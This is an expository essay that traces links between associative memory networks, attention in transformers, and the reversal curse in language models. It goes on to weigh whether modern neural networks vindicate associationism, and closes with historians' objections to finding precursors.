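An associative memory network and a gradient-trained network may both consist of units and weights, but they acquire and use those weights differently:

| | Hopfield's network | Typical gradient-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the weights | One addition for each pattern | Many small changes over many examples |
| What drives a change | The values of the two connected units | The gap between the output and a target |
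| Links | Same weight in both directions | From one layer to the next |
| Result | Returns a stored pattern | Computes an output, including for new inputs |

A small example shows what the error signal adds. Suppose a memory of Kohonen's type must associate the key (1, 0) with the answer 1 and the key (0.6, 0.8) with the answer 0. His rule gives the weights (1, 0), which return 1 for the first key but 0.6 for the second, because the keys overlap. Repeating the pairs would only make both answers larger. Over many repetitions, the Widrow-Hoff rule moves the weights to (1, −0.75), so the second answer becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.

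The two approaches overlap, because a one-step calculation can also find the weights with the smallest squared error. Poggio showed in the 1970s that the best linear memory uses weights of this kind, and that Kohonen's memory is a special case of it. For the two keys above, the calculation gives (1, −0.75). However, it needs all the pairs at once and has no such simple form for a network with many layers.

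Hopfield's network is also "error-correcting", but only in the sense that it repairs a faulty cue during recall. Its weights don't change, and it receives no signal that a weight is wrong. Willshaw used the psychologists' distinction between classical and operant conditioning to explain the corresponding difference between his associative memories and a simple perceptron.

The most important difference is in how the networks handle new inputs. Hopfield reported that his network could generalise to some extent, by sorting an unfamiliar input into the category of the stored pattern it most resembles. But it cannot learn a rule that does not show up in the correlations between pairs of units. One example is the problem that the Rescorla-Wagner rule could not solve, in which food follows cue A or cue B but not both. With 1 for present and −1 for absent, the four cases of (A, B, food) are (1,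 1, −1), (1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). Any two units agree in two cases and disagree in the other two, so every weight is 0 and the network stores nothing. A gradient-trained network with hidden units can learn this problem.

Hopfield's network could recall patterns without symmetrical links, though it made more errors when he kept only one of the two links between each pair of units. Symmetrical links cannot, however, produce an ordered sequence, which Hartley had explained by one-way associations. When Hopfield added one-way links from each pattern to the next, the network moved through the patterns in order, but it never produced a sequence of more than four patterns and did not follow even those sequences faithfully.

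In 2024 Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton. The Boltzmann machine, which Hinton developed with Terrence Sejnowski, builds on Hopfield's network. Its units switch at random, with probabilities that depend on the energy, and some of them can be hidden. Its learning rule compares two situations:

change in weight = rate × (joint activity with data present − joint activity when the network runs freely)

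The first term in the Boltzmann machine's learning rule is Hebb's rule. The second subtracts what the network already produces without the data, so learning stops when the two terms are equal. The Boltzmann machine is partway between associative memory networks and gradient-trained networks because it combines Hebb's local products with a form of error correction.

### High-capacity networks and the match with attention

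In 2016, Hopfield and Dmitry Krotov returned to the storage limit. The energy of the 1982 network depends on the square of the overlap between its current state and each stored pattern. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with steeper functions, which favour one close match over several weak ones much more strongly.

The two-cue problem shows the effect of cubing the overlaps instead of squaring them. The correct answer, (1, 1, −1), is one of the four stored cases, and (1, 1, 1) is wrong. The correct answer has an overlap of 3 with itself and −1 with each of the other three cases, while the wrong one has overlaps of 1, 1, 1 and −3. The squares add up to 12 for both, so the old network scores them equally. The cubes add up to 24 for the correct answer and −24 for the wrong one. With cubes, the number of random patterns a network can store grows roughly with the square of the number of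 units, and with an exponential function it grows exponentially.

The 1982 network adds all its patterns together in one set of weights, while the newer high-capacity networks compare the state with each pattern separately and so need a separate record of each. Willshaw defines a store as local if each location serves only one message. The high-capacity networks avoid Glanvill's problem largely by giving up the shared medium that had made Hartley's theory look modern.

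*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer et al., 2020) extended this design to units with continuous values. Each update computes the overlap of the network's state with every stored pattern, multiplies the overlaps by a constant, and raises *e* to the power of each result. Dividing these exponentials by their sum gives weights that add up to 1. The new state is the average of the stored patterns, weighted accordingly.

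This resolves the case that the four-unit network got right only by luck. The stored patterns are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the state (1, 1, −1, 1) has overlaps of 2 and −2 with them. With a constant of 1, the shares are 0.982 and 0.018, so after one step the new state is about (1, 0.96, −0.96, −1), which is almost exactly the first pattern.

Ramsauer and colleagues proved that this update is the same as the central step of attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a text. For each position, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query and a key, which are used for matching, and a value, which holds the information to be combined. The network calculates the overlap between one position's query and the keys of the positions available to it, turns the overlaps into shares by the same formula, and averages the values using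 those shares as weights. The two calculations are identical if the state is used as the query and the stored patterns as both the keys and the values.

The proof shows that attention recalls by content, as an associative memory does. It doesn't show that a transformer learns as Hopfield's network does, because attention searches only the words of the current text, doesn't store them after the text ends, and changes no weights. The weights that produce the queries, keys and values come from gradient training on a vast body of text. A transformer also usually performs the attention step once in each layer, whereas the 1982 network repeats its update until it settles.

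Poggio thinks that Hopfield's network is the wrong ancestor. It recalls a pattern from part of the same pattern, but attention uses a key to find a value, which can be something else. This makes it more like the nets of Willshaw and Kohonen, and like Poggio's own work from 1973 onwards, to which he gives a prominent place. In particular, he connects attention to radial basis function networks, whose output depends on how far the input lies from a set of stored centres. If a query *q* and a key *k* both have length 1, the squared distance between them is

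|*q* − *k*|² = 2 − 2 × overlap

Ranking keys by overlap then gives the same order as ranking them by closeness, and a bell-shaped function of distance gives identical shares.

He also reports an experiment in which researchers replaced both main components of a small image-recognition transformer, attention and the feed-forward layers, with modules of this kind. Accuracy on three standard image datasets fell from 75.6% to 75.1%, from 49.9% to 48.3%, and from 32.0% to 31.1%. Such modules can evidently do the same job in a small network, but the result is weaker evidence about large language models.

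Poggio concludes from this that deep learning works because it "rediscovered" associative memory, and that associative memory is the basis of intelligence in general. "Rediscovered" here means that deep learning resembles associative memory, not that it was influenced by it. Researchers added attention to neural networks in 2014 to help translation programs find the relevant words in the source sentence.

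Poggio also uses "associative memory" very broadly. His earliest example in nature is the innate reflex, which links a stimulus directly to a movement. Associationists explained associations by experience, so for them an innate reflex was not one. Poggio also notes that attention has the form of the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which statisticians use to predict a value by averaging similar cases. The formula therefore belongs to statistics as much as to the psychology of association.

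### Learned similarity

Attention retrieves the values whose keys resemble the query, but training creates that resemblance. The match with attention is therefore weaker support for the old law of similarity than it might seem.

In the sentence "The dog near the cats barks", a network may need to identify the subject of "barks". If it describes each word by three numbers, which record whether the word is a noun, a verb and singular, then "dog" is (1, 0, 1), "cats" is (1, 0, 0) and "barks" is (0, 1, 1). Compared directly, "barks" has an overlap of 2 with itself, 1 with "dog" and 0 with "cats", so by plain resemblance it would mostly retrieve itself. Training could produce weights that turn "barks" into the query (1, 0, 1), which describes a singular noun, and leave the keys unchanged. The overlaps would then be 2 with "dog" and 1 with each of the other two words. With a constant of 1, "dog"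 would receive 58% of the attention and each of the others 21%.

A transformer matches "barking" with "dog", though the two are not alike, because its weights put a verb's query close to its subject's key, which helped reduce the error in predicting text during training. Each layer has many heads that make such comparisons, each with its own weights, so two words can be close in one head and far apart in another.

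Aristotle and Hume took resemblance as given and used it to explain what comes to mind next. In a transformer, resemblance also needs explaining, and gradient training explains it. Association by contiguity requires that two words have appeared together before, but a trained attention head can connect a verb to a subject it has never appeared with.

### Facts in the weights

Attention operates on the input text, but a language model also stores information that the text does not contain. Poggio describes the feed-forward layers as a second associative memory, whose keys are fixed by training instead of coming from the text.

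Research on editing language models supports something like this, and it draws explicitly on the early networks. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues traced how a GPT model, an earlier relative of the models behind ChatGPT, completes statements such as where the Space Needle is. They found that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network played a decisive part while it processed the subject's name. They then treated one layer's weights as a linear associative memory, citing Kohonen's and Anderson's 1972 papers, with a key for the subject and a value for what the model associates with it. By adding a single product of two lists of numbers to the weights, they could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They chose the addition to disturb other keys as little as possible, because they faced the same problem of crosstalk as Kohonen.

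The edit is a one-pass change of the sort Kohonen described, but gradient training had already stored the original facts and produced the representations that serve as keys. A successful edit also does not prove that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that this kind of tracing was almost no help in predicting which layers were best to edit.

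## Language models and the claim that associationism has been vindicated

The oldest objection to associationism is that links between ideas cannot make up a thought. Philosophers have argued this since the eighteenth century, and critics of neural networks took up the argument in the 1980s. Language models now write essays, programs and mathematical proofs, and Rothschild concludes that the associationists were right about something important. The objection depends on the difference between linking two ideas and having a thought about them. For example, if an engineer edits a language model so that its output places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the edit may have changed a link between two names, or something closer to a belief about where the tower stands.

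### Predication and systematicity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to associationism to Kant and calls it the problem of predication. Someone who thinks of birds and then of flying has not yet thought that birds fly, which can be true or false. The association is a causal relation between two ideas in the person's head, whereas the thought that birds fly is about birds. Fodor called association "semantically transparent" because it adds no structure to the ideas it links.

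Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) is the most influential attack on neural networks as models of the mind. Its main argument is about systematicity, the fact that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that Audrey wronged Max can also think that Max wronged Audrey. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that thoughts have parts and a grammar, much as sentences do. A mind that can put Audrey in the subject's place and Max in the object's can also swap them.

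Links alone have trouble with even a sentence as short as "Audrey wronged Max." In a network that has one unit for each word and strengthens the links between units that are active together, "Audrey wronged Max" and "Max wronged Audrey" strengthen exactly the same three links. One-way links from each word to the next would distinguish the two sentences, but they fail when the network also learns that Max wronged Beth. The unit for "wronged" then leads to both Max and Beth, and nothing records which of them Audrey wronged. A separate unit for each complete sentence would solve the problem, but it would require the large number of units that worried Bain, since a thousand people can wrong one another in 999,000 ways.

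Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network without structured representations is an associationist theory and cannot explain thought. They thought a network that does have them is a way of building a symbol-processing mind out of nerve cells, and that psychologists would learn nothing new about thinking from it.

Walker quotes their complaint that the same arguments had "seemed conclusive" against Hebb and Hull decades earlier, and their fear of a psychology hard to distinguish from "the worst of Hume and Berkeley". Walker agrees that the new networks revived old ideas, but thinks the strengths of those ideas deserve another look as well as their weaknesses.

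Some defenders denied that thought is so orderly. The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Andy Clark wrote that "concepts do not compose most of the time". Rescorla argued that his animals had formed a representation of a whole compound of stimuli and associated it with something else, which allows for some hierarchy. *Connectionism and the language of thought* rejects the choice between mere association and mere implementation, and attributes that choice to a misunderstanding that also lies behind the theory of an inner language. None of these replies produced a network with the abilities that the critics said networks lacked.

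### New combinations and new words

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used meta-learning to train neural networks to combine known parts in new ways. In meta-learning, a network practises on many related tasks until it becomes good at learning new tasks of the same sort. A task might introduce made-up words for three colours and another that means "three times", give a few examples, and ask for the meaning of a new phrase. If the next task gives the words new meanings, memorising them is useless, and only the skill of combining them carries over. Lake and Baroni found that networks trained on a changing stream of such tasks reached human-like systematicity.

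This refutes the claim that neural networks cannot be systematic. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also held that anyone who can think one of the two thoughts about Audrey and Max can also think the other. A network that becomes systematic after special practice does not explain why people always are.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, measured how such an ability develops. They trained small language models from scratch on thousands of invented circles of relatives and friends, with sentences like "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". They tested the models with new names in an unfinished text, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". With 2,000 circles in the training text, the models almost never supplied the right name. With 10,000, they did so 95% of the time. When the 10,000 circles had only one wording each, the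 figure was 13.5%.

The test is easier than it looks, because the right answer in a text of this form is the name that came first, so a model could succeed by copying it. But that rule works for any names, including ones the model has never encountered, whereas a stored association between two ideas applies only to those two.

Children's vocabulary poses a similar problem for associationists, who usually describe learning as slow and gradual. Children know about 6,000 words by the age of six, nearly three for every day of their lives. In one experiment, the psychologist Susan Carey and a colleague asked children for "the chromium tray, not the red one". All of them handed over the olive-green tray, and more than half remembered the word when tested later in other settings.

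According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave networks repeated practice in learning new words, using about as much child-directed speech as a child hears. The networks could then learn a word from one example, without any built-in assumptions about what words can mean. However, they needed training in word learning itself, and it is unclear whether children get anything equivalent.

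In both meta-learning experiments, slow changes to the weights produced a network that learns quickly. This quick learning can happen in the activations while the weights stay fixed. A language model does something similar when it correctly uses a made-up word that a user has just defined. Classical associationists did not distinguish these two kinds of learning, because they expected all learning to happen through the process that forms links.

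### Facts learned in one direction

On the standard analysis, an association works equally well in both directions if nothing else interferes. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that facts in language models do not. They trained GPT-3, an early relative of the models behind ChatGPT, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings, and then asked questions in both orders:

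| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training with the name first, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that had seen other facts in both orders.

A milder form of the effect appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but for the 1,573 parents it identified, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Cruise as her son. The failure affects only facts stored in the weights. If the sentence about Cruise's mother is in the prompt, models can easily answer the reversed question.

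These results do not fit either traditional theory well. A symmetrical association would have worked in both directions, and so would a proposition, because someone who believes that Daphne Barrington directed the film can say who directed it. Associationists can explain a preference for one order. Behaviourists knew that a person who always hears "salt and pepper" moves more easily from salt to pepper than back, and most people are slower to recite the alphabet backwards. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as extreme as the one they found in language models.

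The reversal curse is also different from a failure of systematicity. GPT-4 could read and write a sentence about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son as easily as one about Tom Cruise's mother, but it often failed to produce Cruise's name when given Pfeiffer's.

Gradient training explains the asymmetry. While a model learns to predict "Pfeiffer" from "Tom Cruise's mother is", the loss measures only how well it predicts what comes next, so training does not favor changes that would help it predict "Cruise" from "Pfeiffer". Hebb's rule, as engineers write it, would have strengthened the links in both directions equally, because the product of the two activities is the same either way. The curse is therefore evidence that the models do not learn from co-occurrence alone.

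#### Repairing the curse

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two ways of training models to use information from both directions. In masked training, a model has to fill in hidden words from the words on either side. The other method leaves the model reading from left to right, but first shows it a copy of the sentence with some words hidden. The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding the name that the reversed question would ask for:

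| Test material | Masked training | Masked copy first | Name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

So the models could recall a name from the other half of a fact only if training had made them predict it in that direction. Even when they succeeded, their internal activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. The researchers concluded that the models had probably stored two separate entries, although they could not rule out a more complicated connection between them. A person who learns a fact and uses it in both directions would seem to need only one entry.

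Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added training sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about whom Alice married. A model with a billion weights then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none, although its training data included no reversed facts.

They also proved that this works in a simple transformer with one layer. The main idea is visible in a table of four numbers, which give the strength of the step from each of two people, Alice and Bob, to each of them. "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a strength of 1 from Alice to Bob. The question is what strength, *x*, training will give to the step from Bob to Alice. Many tables fit the training sentences, and gradient training in this kind of network favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm,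 a measure of size that is lower for tables with repeated patterns. For a table with two rows and two columns,

norm = √(sum of the squares + 2 × |difference between the diagonal products|)

If the other two numbers are 0, the norm is √(1 + *x*² + 2*x*), which is 1 + *x*. This is smallest when *x* is 0, so the model learns no link from Bob to Alice. The sentences about names add a strength of 1 from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. For *x* between 0 and 1, the norm is then √(3 + *x*² + 2(1 − *x*)), which falls from 2.24 when *x* is 0 to 2 when *x* is 1. The model now learns a link from Bob to Alice, although no sentence led from Bob to Alice. The full proof also assumes that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites.

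Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, traced the difficulty to names. They gave each person and each relation its own fixed symbol and trained ordinary transformers on facts about them. The models learned to reverse new facts, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98. A model scores 1 if it always ranks the right answer first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. When they replaced the symbols with names made of several parts, as in real text, the models could no longer reverse new facts. Wang and Sun suspect that a model represents a person differently when it reads the name than when it is about to produce it, so what it learns with one representation does not carry over to the other.

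In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the models seemed to learn how relations such as "father" and "son" are connected. After seeing only that A is the father of B, they could name A's son more than 95% of the time under the best conditions. They did much worse when they were given B and had to name A. Models that do not generate text from left to right did not have this problem.

A model also should not reverse every statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid reversal of "A is B". If Audrey wronged Max, Max did not necessarily wrong Audrey. Reversing a fact correctly usually requires a different relation, such as "son" instead of "father", and a symmetrical link between two names does not specify any relation.

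#### The curse in more recent models

The effect is much smaller in more recent models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Without thinking first, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it had stored. When it could write out its thoughts before answering, the gap shrank from about nine percentage points to two.

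In multiple-choice questions, the models found reversed questions no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. A simpler explanation is that the options let a model follow the same order as the training text. If the question is which band first played at the Boardwalk and Oasis is among the options, the model can start from Oasis and arrive at the Boardwalk. Thinking may help in a similar way, by letting the model name likely bands and check each one. People do this too when they cannot remember a name, and Aristotle would have called it recollection.

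### Which arguments from incapacity have fallen

In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why networks with distributed representations could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. As of late 2026, this is no longer defensible as a claim about what networks can do. As Rothschild points out, networks now beat people at chess and Go, write poetry and solve problems from the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Solving an Olympiad problem requires keeping track throughout of which object stands in which relation to which other, so a system that could not tell "Audrey wronged Max" from "Max wronged Audrey" could not do it.

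The argument that networks trained on statistical patterns must be limited to simple recognition tasks has failed. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated learning by "statistical modeling" as a serious weakness, but it turned out to be powerful enough for Olympiad mathematics. The argument that networks cannot learn from one example has also failed, at least for examples in a prompt.

Present-day networks do not refute the argument about predication, because it was about bare pairs of ideas and these networks contain much more than that. In a transformer, what follows "wronged" can depend on "Audrey" and on the position of each name in the sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn's other possibility also remains open. A network that solves Olympiad problems may implement something like the symbol processing they had in mind, even though no one designed it to. Its success does not show whether it does, so researchers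 would have to look inside the network to find out.

### Rothschild's modest associationism

Rothschild asks what we could conclude about people if AI systems turn out to be good models of how people learn. He acknowledges that these systems train on far more data than any human encounters and make mistakes that people do not. But he thinks they are a reasonable provisional model, because they face learning tasks similar to ours and nobody yet has a well-developed theory of how people learn to talk, recognise objects or plan.

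His main finding about AI is that supervised learning drives systems that look very different from one another. Supervised learning is training towards a known correct answer. That answer can come from people, as with labelled photographs, but for a language model it comes from the text.

Image generators use a less obvious version. Training adds random noise to a picture and trains the network to predict that noise. If a pixel had a brightness of 0.6 and the noise raised it to 0.9, the correct answer for that pixel is 0.3. After training, the network can start with pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture appears.

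Chess is harder to treat this way because the only feedback is a win or a loss at the end. Temporal-difference learning, which compares each prediction with the next one, provides a target after every move.

Rothschild says that this is more than a matter of description. Almost any problem can be given a score, but that does not mean a network can learn from it. In June 2026 he gave the example of deep networks failing to recover Newton's laws from observations of bodies that obey them. The discovery was that language, images and games could all be turned into problems that networks can learn in practice.

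He sees several old associationist ideas in this. Thorndike and Skinner believed that a few simple laws of learning apply to almost everything an animal or a person can learn, and gradient training works for text, pictures and games. Associationists thought that learning was gradual, and gradient training makes many small changes. Error correction, which some critics regard as a departure from associationism, has been part of associationism's best-known theory of conditioning since 1972. Associationists also wanted to explain learning without rules or symbols, and backpropagation uses neither.

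Rothschild also sets three limits on the claim:

- **What training produces need not be associative.** The slow adjustment of the weights is largely associationist, in his view, but the trained system does something much more like reasoning than like conditioning.
- **Architecture matters.** Convolution makes a network treat every small area of an image in the same way, attention structures how a transformer learns from text, and an image generator removes noise in a repeated process that is not itself learning. Associationist psychologists had no counterpart to these, and usually recognised only two kinds of learning, classical and operant conditioning.
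- **Empiricism does not follow.** A general learning mechanism may work on top of innate biases about number, space or other people's goals. On this point Rothschild is more cautious than a strong empiricist reading of Buckner's argument would be. But he thinks that AI has undermined the argument, which goes back to Plato, that knowledge must be innate because nobody could learn it.

The first of these limits is a significant concession. Hume wanted to explain how one thought leads to another, as did James in his writing on the stream of thought. On Rothschild's view, AI supports an associationist theory of how a mind becomes able to move from one thought to the next, but not of how it does so.

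### Association or gradient training?

The critics argued that association cannot produce structured thought. Rothschild answers that gradient-trained networks do produce it, but this refutes the critics only if gradient training is a form of association. It is a fair reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they put neural networks in the same category as the theories of Hume, Hebb and Hull. Someone who does not accept that classification can agree that the networks succeed and still deny that association explains why.

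One test is whether the numbers that change during learning still link things the learner has experienced. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule they do, because each number is the strength of a link between a cue, such as a light, and an outcome, such as a shock, that the animal has experienced. The same is true when a statistician fits a straight line to house prices by gradient descent, because the one weight links floor area to price. The resemblance is exact, so defenders of associationism have good reason to claim this kind of learning.

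In a deep network, most weights connect one hidden unit to another. Neither unit has to represent anything in the training data, and training changes the weight according to its effect on an error many layers away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes associative learning as mirroring contingencies in the world without adding structure of its own. Ma and colleagues' experiment is hard to reconcile with that description. Their model acquired a link from Bob to Alice because the link made the whole set of weights simpler, although no training example showed Alice following Bob. Deep learning owes much of its success to effects like this, in which training on some examples changes what a network does with others.

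Rothschild might reply that by associationism he means something more abstract, namely a single, gradual, error-driven way of learning. The question is then how distinctive that view is. He contrasts it with Bayesian theories, on which a learner starts with a set of hypotheses and revises their probabilities as evidence comes in. Those theories also apply one formula everywhere, but he points out that someone has to supply a new set of hypotheses for each subject. But someone also has to choose an architecture, a loss and suitable training data for each kind of network, and his own account of AI's progress gives much of the credit to people who made these choices well. Network designers do specify far less by hand, but that is a difference of degree.

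The history of networks is a rough test of which ingredient matters. Hopfield's network, which used the rule closest to Bain's and James's, could store and complete patterns but could not learn the two-cue problem. Networks with hidden units and backpropagation can learn it, and all the successes on Rothschild's list depend on backpropagation. Both approaches used gradual change. The difference came from an error signal that reaches every layer, which no associationist had proposed before the age of computers.

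The success of language models is good evidence that a general, gradual, error-driven procedure can produce structured thought. It is weaker evidence for association, unless "association" means any procedure of that kind. In that case, Thorndike and Skinner were right that simple laws of learning could apply very widely, but wrong about what the laws were.

Some evidence from animals counts against the idea that people learn gradually in this way. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has argued that the smooth learning curves in textbooks result from averaging across animals. If ten rats each switched suddenly from never responding to always responding, the first on trial 1, the second on trial 2 and so on, their average response rate would rise by ten percentage points per trial, although no rat had learned gradually. Gallistel found that individual animals' responses usually did change abruptly.

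Associationists can reply by citing the meta-learning experiments, which show that a network can learn slowly over a long period and then pick up new things at once. An animal's sudden learning might likewise depend on much slower learning earlier in its life. But if this is how associationists explain the rats' behaviour, they need evidence that the rats did this slower learning before the experiment.

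Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said in a 2025 interview that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature". Rothschild agrees that animals do not receive labelled examples, but suggests that they may construct their own. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense, and what it then senses serves as the correct answer. The activity of dopamine cells, which resembles the error in temporal-difference learning, also suggests that brains learn from their own predictions, though neuroscientists disagree about what it signals. If the brain does learn this way, researchers still need to find out how it determines the change to each connection, since the method that artificial networks use has no known counterpart in living tissue.

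## What historians make of long genealogies for neural networks

Many historians distrust, on principle, claims that an early thinker anticipated a modern theory, such as the claim that Aristotle or Hume anticipated deep learning. They argue that later readers create "precursors" by picking out of an old text whatever resembles a theory its author never knew. Tracing deep learning back to Aristotle also leaves out the logic, engineering and physics that supplied much of the technology.

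### Objections to looking for precursors

The English historian Quentin Skinner wrote the best-known attack on claims that one thinker anticipated another, *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (Skinner, 1969). One of his examples was the remark that Locke's theory of signs anticipated Berkeley's metaphysics. He called such remarks meaningless, since Locke can hardly have intended to anticipate Berkeley. He argued more generally that a historian cannot describe people as doing something they could not have understood as a description of what they did.

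Under this rule, a historian can say that Bain explained how experience strengthens the connections between nerve circuits, because Bain would have agreed with that description, but not that he designed an artificial neuron, because he could not have agreed with that. Most engineers who use the word "anticipated", however, mean only that someone had a similar idea earlier, which can be true whatever Locke or Bain was trying to do.

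Skinner also wanted historians to find out what a writer's contemporaries were arguing about before interpreting the text. A later reply, *The Role of Contexts in Understanding and Explanation*, accepts this as a useful rule of thumb but denies that it is necessary for understanding a text. The rule would have helped Wang and Raj, who took Aristotle's "common sense" in its everyday meaning.

The French historian and philosopher of science Georges Canguilhem was harsher. In *A Vital Rationalist*, a selection of his writings in English, he borrows J. T. Clark's phrase "the precursor virus". He defines a precursor as someone who went partway along a path that someone else later explored to the end, and he objects that the two are seldom on the same path. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in antiquity that the earth goes round the sun, and Copernicus invoked his authority. Canguilhem does not count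 Aristarchus as a precursor, because Copernicus worked the hypothesis into a rational system and rejected all earlier astronomy for lacking one.

His example from biology is closer to the case of neural networks. In the eighteenth century Pierre Louis de Maupertuis supposed that hereditary particles combine when animals mate, and calculated whether an abnormality that recurred in a family could be due to chance. Many historians therefore call him a forerunner of Gregor Mendel. But Maupertuis's contemporaries studied hybrids and monsters to settle how embryos form, or who had fathered whom. Mendel set himself the problem of following single characters from one generation to the next, and bred large numbers of plants to do it. The two men's answers sound alike if a reader ignores the questions they were trying to answer.

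Canguilhem allows a historian to say that one researcher finished what another started only after showing that both asked the same questions, for the same reasons, with the same guiding concepts. Hardly anything meets this test. The Rescorla-Wagner and Widrow-Hoff rules don't, although their formulas are almost the same, because the psychologists wanted to explain what rats learn and the engineers wanted a device that adjusts itself. The test works well for deciding whether two people worked on the same project, but it is too strict for deciding whether they described the same mechanism.

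Canguilhem and Skinner also disagree about how historians may use present-day knowledge. Skinner denied that there are perennial problems to which writers of every age contribute. Canguilhem thought that the history of a science has to start from its current state, and that a new discovery can make an old work intelligible for the first time, as happened with Mendel's. On his view, historians may use what they know about how networks learn to help them read Hartley, as long as they don't credit him with the idea of such networks.

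Psychologists have a tradition of naming founders, and critics object to the motives behind it. In *History, Origin Myth, and Ideology* (1974), Franz Samelson examined the psychologist Gordon Allport's claim, made in a standard handbook, that the philosopher Auguste Comte discovered social psychology. Samelson argued that Allport had selected what suited psychologists' picture of their field. Such an origin myth makes present-day views look like the discovery of a great thinker, which gives them an authority not based on evidence. In *The myth of Kurt Lewin and the rhetoric of collective memory*, Billig found a similar pattern in textbooks that describe Kurt Lewin as the father of social psychology. The textbook writers usually use the passive voice, which lets them avoid saying who holds this opinion.

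A single textbook can establish such a story for decades. Hilgard, Leary and McGuire (1991) report in *The History of Psychology* that in 1962 three-quarters of American undergraduate courses on the subject relied mainly on Edwin Boring's history of experimental psychology, first published in 1929. Later historians complained that Boring had treated the past as a series of causes of the present, and that he had adopted a misreading of Wilhelm Wundt, the founder of the first psychological laboratory, from one of Wundt's pupils.

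Hilgard and colleagues also describe two more radical views. Kurt Danziger questioned whether terms such as "association" have meant the same thing in different periods, and Roger Smith concluded in 1988 that historians should abandon "the history of psychology" because it has no single continuous subject. Danziger's doubt is reasonable, since Locke used "association" for a kind of madness and Hume for the basis of everyday reasoning. But Smith's conclusion fits associationism less well than it fits psychology as a whole, because later writers knowingly changed an idea they had taken from earlier ones. Hartley took association from Locke, Bain acknowledged Hartley, James quoted both Hartley and Bain, and Hebb used James's work.

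### Walker's case for comparison

Defenders of comparison argue that it can teach something even where there was no influence. John Sutton compared Descartes with the connectionists on those terms, though he granted that the comparison was anachronistic. Walker, a psychologist of animal learning, made a more practical case in 1992. He surveyed writers from 1850 to 1950 who held some mixture of three views that he also found in modern connectionism: that experience determines most human abilities, that it does so by linking pairs of elements, and that the mechanisms of the mind are those of the brain. He did not think the failure of the old theories showed that connectionism was mistaken.

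His best example comes from Spencer, who denied that a single excited fibre or cell produces consciousness of an object, and thought that slightly different views of a thing excite different collections of cells. Spencer compared the brain to a piano. A player can strike more than 75 million combinations of five keys on a hundred-key piano, so a fairly small group of cells could serve a very large number of perceptions. These overlapping combinations are closer to a distributed representation than Bain's separate cells for each thing learned.

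In Walker's account, Spencer and James kept ordinary thoughts in their theories and used nerve connections to explain how one follows another. Thorndike replaced the thoughts with connections, first for cats and later for people. He advised schools to rely on repetition and tests, and counted how often thousands of words appear in print so that teachers would know which to drill. James, who had taught him, wrote a foreword to his 1905 textbook and wondered whether he had become "a high priest of the American text-book Moloch".

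In 1931, twenty years before Minsky's learning machine, Clark Hull and his colleagues built two electrical devices that imitated simple conditioning. In one, switches let a battery charge a set of capacitors, and the device then responded to stimuli near the one it had been trained on. The other used heaters and mercury regulators, arranged so that it learned only if the signal came before the event it predicted.

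Walker thought much about the new networks was original. Earlier writers had relied mostly on speculation and animal experiments, whereas the new connectionists could build a network on a computer and see what it did. Unlike the behaviourists, they also did not insist on connecting only stimuli and responses that an observer can identify.

The comparison then yields a warning, which is useful whether or not modern modellers had read Hull. Hull wanted to explain all behaviour by habits that grow with repetition, but some of his rats did something no habit had taught them. He had trained them to run past a closed door and come back to it before it opened, yet some went straight through the first time they found it open. Hull had to add to his theory internal acts that stood for goals. Walker saw modern modellers making similar additions. In 1986, David Zipser gave a navigation network some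 units that recognised landmarks, although the approach was supposed to do without units with such specific jobs.

Some of the lessons are out of date. Walker doubted that procedures needing hundreds of repetitions to learn the two-cue problem had much to offer teachers, but he was writing long before anyone had trained a language model. His survey also covers almost only psychologists, so it cannot show how much the networks owe to other fields.

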